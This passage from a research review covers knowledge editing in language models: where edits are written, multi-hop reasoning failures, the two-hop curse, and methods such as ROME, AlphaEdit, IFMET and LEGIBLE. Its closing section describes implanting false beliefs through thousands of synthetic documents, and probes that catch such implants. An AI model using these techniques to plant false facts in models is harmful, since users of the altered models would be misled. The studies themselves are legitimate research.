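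This is good evidence that where an edit is made can matter, because they used the same kind of fine-tuning everywhere and let it change the same number of weights in most of the places they compared. But the advantage was small when they changed every athlete of one sport to golf, and they didn't test multi-hop questions. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) comes closer to testing them. It reports that its method, which selects individual neurons to edit, did better than other locate-then-edit methods, including on a score that covers reasoning from the new fact.

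All these studies have to infer where a model stores a fact. Two groups avoided this by training facts into weights they chose and then removing those facts, which is called unlearning. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two models facts about fictitious authors by updating only a random tenth of the vectors in the second MLP matrices, the kind of matrix that ROME edits. They then tried to remove the facts by changing either the same vectors or a different random tenth. Using four unlearning methods, they found no significant difference between the two choices in how well the models forgot these facts and kept others.

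Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, planted the personal details of invented people in a random selection of individual weights. AlphaEdit, used for unlearning, changed those weights no more than others. This was almost inevitable, since AlphaEdit rewrites whole matrices and can't single out scattered weights. The researchers also restricted a simple unlearning method to the weights where they had planted the details. After further training on other people's details, the models treated this way revealed the fewest of the supposedly forgotten email addresses. For phone and driver's licence numbers, though, an ordinary method that didn't use the location did equally well.

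The two results are compatible if the location of an edit matters little for what a model answers afterward and more for whether the old information is gone. The relearning experiment by Guo and colleagues is consistent with this. But Boglioni and colleagues, unlike Lee and colleagues, didn't run their simple method on the wrong weights for comparison, so its success may not be due to the location. They also caution that ordinary models may not store facts in such limited places.

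If the old fact survives an edit, a model could answer "Rishi Sunak" when asked directly and still rely on Boris Johnson in a multi-hop question. This could explain only some of the failures, since models in RippleEdits rarely gave the old answer.

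## Experiments inside edited models, and other ways of writing a fact

A model that answers a multi-hop question directly, without writing out the steps, has to find the facts it needs and combine them in a single pass through its layers. This is called latent composition. For "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" the model must find Rishi Sunak before it can look up his wife. The layers run in a fixed order, so if the model finds Sunak only at layer 20, it can't use facts about his marriage that are stored at layer 10.

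Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) proposed this account in *Hopping Too Late*. In the models they studied, the bridge entity appeared in earlier layers and the second lookup happened in later ones. Many failures occurred because the bridge entity appeared too late for the second lookup. When they copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, the model could answer some of the questions it had previously got wrong.

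*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* found the same order in GPT-J. At the last token of two-hop questions, traces of the bridge entity peaked at layers 15 to 17 and traces of the answer at layers 21 to 24. Removing the bridge entity from the hidden state at layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the right answer, while removing an unrelated token had no noticeable effect. So GPT-J seems to retrieve the same fact from shallow MLP layers when the question names the subject, and from deeper ones when the subject is a bridge entity.

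Locate-then-edit methods rewrite only the shallower layers, so they should do worst on second-hop edits, where the question never names the edited subject. One such method, PMET, reached 64.3% on first-hop edits and 2.9% on second-hop edits.

### Editing at different depths

*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* tested the account more directly by running ROME at different layers of GPT-J. It used 240 first-hop and 359 second-hop edits from MQuAKE and a prompt that encouraged direct answers. The table gives accuracy on two-hop questions and specificity on 100 CounterFact cases, both in per cent.

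| Layers edited | First-hop edits | Second-hop edits | Average of the two | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

First-hop edits work best in early layers and second-hop edits in late ones, as the account predicts. First-hop edits do worse in later layers partly because the subject's key depends more on the surrounding words there, so at layer 20 ROME often fails even on a reworded direct question. After first-hop edits, the model recalled the new fact in 92.5% of cases at layer 5 but only 31.7% at layer 20. The pattern remains after dividing accuracy by these recall rates, with relative accuracy falling from 31% to 10% for first-hop edits and rising from 5% to 36% for second-hop edits.

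In these results, ROME loses accuracy when the model has to use the new object as an intermediate step, but it does far worse when the new object is the answer and the question describes the edited subject without naming it. This gap may depend on the model or the questions, because ROME's RippleEdits scores with Llama-2-7B-chat show it only for facts about popular subjects.

Writing the same fact into six layers nearly doubled the average, but the whole gain came from second-hop edits, and accuracy on first-hop edits fell. Specificity also fell sharply, and the model now preferred the new object for most neighbouring subjects. The new object is the right answer after a second-hop edit, so a model that produces it almost regardless of the question will score well on those edits. This probably accounts for some of the 39.8%.

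After a first-hop edit, such a strong signal can make the model output the new object, which is the bridge entity, instead of the final answer. The team measured this by barring the bridge entity from the output and counting how many more answers came out right. Of the answers that were right once it was barred, the bridge entity had displaced 3.2% before editing, 29.8% after an edit at layer 5, and 55.8% after the six-layer edit. The old fact also survived in 46% of cases, where the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable tokens.

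*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* describes IFMET, a method that changes the deeper layers in a more targeted way. To change Spain's capital to Hartford, IFMET first makes an ordinary edit in the shallow layers, then edits deeper layers using the two-hop prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". Without chain-of-thought, its multi-hop accuracy on MQuAKE was 23.0%, compared with 11.2% for PMET. On cases where the edited facts come late in the chain, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4%.

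IFMET needed both the deeper edit and the two-hop prompt. On a smaller set of cases, full IFMET scored 28.4%, compared with 17.7% when the deeper edit used a single-hop prompt and 15.1% when the two-hop prompt edited shallow layers. PMET scored 15.9%. IFMET's designers conclude that the deeper layers hold knowledge that ordinary edits leave unchanged. But the two-hop prompt also ties the new fact to a description of Spain instead of its name, which could explain some of the gain. The prompts came from MQuAKE's own triples, which may have made the test easier.

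### The two-hop curse

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every layer, but models taught facts this way also have trouble with latent composition, which means combining facts without writing out the reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on pairs of invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled the facts and could usually combine them with chain-of-thought. Without it, they did no better than chance on questions such as where Russ's spouse was born. The first version of the paper called this the two-hop curse.

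The wrong order of layers can't explain this result. About half of the pairs should be in the right order by chance, so if order were the only problem, the model should have succeeded on some of them. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, and the model still failed.

The models did better when only one of the facts was new. For example, Llama 3 8B learned that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and was then asked questions about Scala that didn't name it. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the questions correctly, although it recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones when asked directly. This setup is close to a first-hop edit in MQuAKE.

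Balesni and colleagues suspect that training never connects two uses of the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output. To find the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the model needs Hay as the input to another lookup, and the hidden state that leads to the word "Hay" may not work as that input. This would also explain why chain-of-thought helps, since the model writes out "Hay" and can then read it as input.

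### Writing the new object as the model reads it

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tests this idea on edited models and uses it to build an editing method. Shi separates two kinds of multi-hop question. When the answer is the new object itself, models fine-tuned on the edit sentence and six paraphrases get 81% to 89% right. When the new object is an intermediate step to a fact the model already knew, the fine-tuned models score about 30%, while the unedited models score 51% to 54% on the same chains with the original facts.

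Of the 300 two-hop MQuAKE cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5-7B, 241 end in the new object, so a method can get a high multi-hop accuracy while hardly ever using a new fact as a bridge.

To find out what goes wrong, Shi looked at the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, for example "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" after an edit that makes her a citizen of Latvia. He replaced only this state, at one layer, with the state the unedited model has when it reads "Latvia" in the sentence "This is about Latvia". On prompts that the model had to complete, the accuracy of models edited by fine-tuning and similar methods rose from 21–28% to 35–55%, depending on the model. This is close to the 43–51% that unedited models reach on such prompts with their own facts. Inserting the old country or an unrelated entity gave at most 20%.

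So the edited models can still do the second lookup if they get the right input. The layer matters too, because in unedited models, inserting the bridge entity at a late layer no longer helped.

Shi's method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce this input by itself. It adds two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

L = L_text + w (L_read + L_keep), where L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

- L_text is the usual loss on the edit sentence and its paraphrases.
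- h(d) is the edited model's hidden state at the last token of a description d, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya".
- e(o) is the unedited model's hidden state at the same layer when it reads the new object o in "This is about o".
- L_keep is a similar distance for three other subjects of the same relation. It penalises any change in their hidden states.
- w is the weight of the two added terms, which Shi set to 3.

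For this comparison, Shi chose the layer where the second lookup no longer depends on the bridge entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, this was layer 24 of 28. The table gives two percentages, the accuracy on the 213 questions that use the new object as a bridge and the share of facts with the same relation but other subjects that survived the edit. The last column gives the range across the three models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Neighbouring facts kept |
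| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit, original facts | 54 | 51 | 52 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 30 | 30 | 30 | 26–42 |
| CaKE | 27 | 34 | 31 | 25–39 |
| Self-distillation | 34 | 38 | 38 | 33–43 |
| AlphaEdit | 53 | 46 | 48 | 93–99 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 | 62 | 63 | 46–66 |

LEGIBLE does better than unedited models do with their own facts. Shi attributes this to models often storing their own facts in a form that suits direct answers better than further lookups. When he used LEGIBLE to rewrite true facts that Qwen2.5-7B already knew, the model's accuracy on the original chains rose from 54% to 67%, although the training added no information.

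The choice of target seems to matter more than having an extra loss at that position. When Shi kept everything else the same but replaced e(o) with the vector that makes the model output the new object's name, accuracy dropped to 22–23%. The scoring is generous because it accepts the right answer anywhere in a short output. Under a stricter score, LEGIBLE still reached 45% to 53%, compared with 30% to 37% for the original facts. Its weakness is that it still damages a third to a half of the neighbouring facts (last column).

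### What AlphaEdit's results say about location

AlphaEdit comes close to the models' own level on these questions, even though it has no term for the bridge entity. But it answers only 2% to 12% of two-hop questions when the second fact is edited, alone or with the first. The question then describes the edited subject without naming it, while AlphaEdit ties the new fact to the subject's name. Fine-tuning has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

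Shi attributes AlphaEdit's success to writing the edit into the early MLP layers at the subject, "where the model keeps its own facts". The hidden states are consistent with this explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge resembled the new entity more than the old one in 68% of the relevant layers after AlphaEdit, compared with about half after fine-tuning. Across 18 methods and variants, this share correlated strongly with accuracy (0.95).

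That is good evidence that the state of the bridge matters, but weaker evidence about where the model stores the fact. AlphaEdit differs from fine-tuning in where it writes, but also in how it computes the update and protects other facts, and Shi didn't run AlphaEdit at other layers. The ROME experiment in GPT-J did vary the layer, and early edits did better on first-hop questions. But an early edit would help even if the old fact were stored elsewhere, because it leaves more layers for the second lookup. LEGIBLE reaches higher scores while changing weights throughout the network.

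### Does the model need practice in reasoning?

Other researchers think the edited model lacks training in using the new fact. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) designed CaKE around the pathways, or circuits, through which a model combines facts, because they think editing a few layers doesn't connect the new fact to them. For each edit, another language model writes short exercises that require the new fact at different steps of a chain, and the edited model trains on them.

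Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) argue in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* that updating knowledge is a reasoning problem. Their model generates multi-hop questions about the new information and answers them with that information in the prompt. They then train it to give the same answers without the information in the prompt. This method is the self-distillation in the table.

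In Shi's comparison, CaKE raised the overall multi-hop score but was no better than plain fine-tuning when the new object was a bridge. Its gains came from questions whose answers already appeared in its training text. Self-distillation added four to eight points. But Shi used only about five practice questions per edit, so more practice might help more.

The two-hop curse is also hard to reconcile with the practice view. Balesni and colleagues included 450 worked examples in the training data, with both facts and the two-hop answer, and the models still couldn't combine other pairs of facts. But they did combine facts about the same people, at least sometimes, when both facts appeared in the same training document. The content of the training text can therefore affect whether a model combines two facts.

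### Training on synthetic documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. For each fact, they started from a description of a world in which it is true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. To implant the facts with AlphaEdit instead, they split the same descriptions into single-sentence edits.

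Three tests checked whether the model used the fact when the prompt didn't mention it. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the team dropped ambiguous answers. The models trained on documents usually applied the false fact, except when it was extremely implausible. AlphaEdit mostly failed, and giving it many rewordings of each claim didn't consistently improve its results.

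The variety of the documents mattered. When Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 paraphrases of the description instead of varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the indirect tests. Shi's fine-tuning baseline used only seven sentences per edit, so its poor results don't show that training on text can never make a fact usable. However, the documents for one fact come to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate, whereas LEGIBLE needs about 11 seconds on one graphics processor.

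The comparison with AlphaEdit is not entirely fair, because AlphaEdit is meant for short triples and the team struggled to turn detailed stories into that form. The tests also let the model write out its reasoning, so they don't measure latent composition. Unlike MQuAKE's chain-of-thought test, however, they use questions that don't themselves lead the model to the edited fact.

Facts that contradict basic knowledge stayed fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. Probes trained on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements caught most of the falsehoods. They missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ends, and three of the five dated shortly before that point.

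A later study, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026), found less carry-over. Training a model on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the sentiment of its answers to directly related questions, but not its behaviour on practical tasks. The kind of belief may explain the difference. Code for an oven needs a baking temperature, but few tasks depend so directly on a view of the gig economy.
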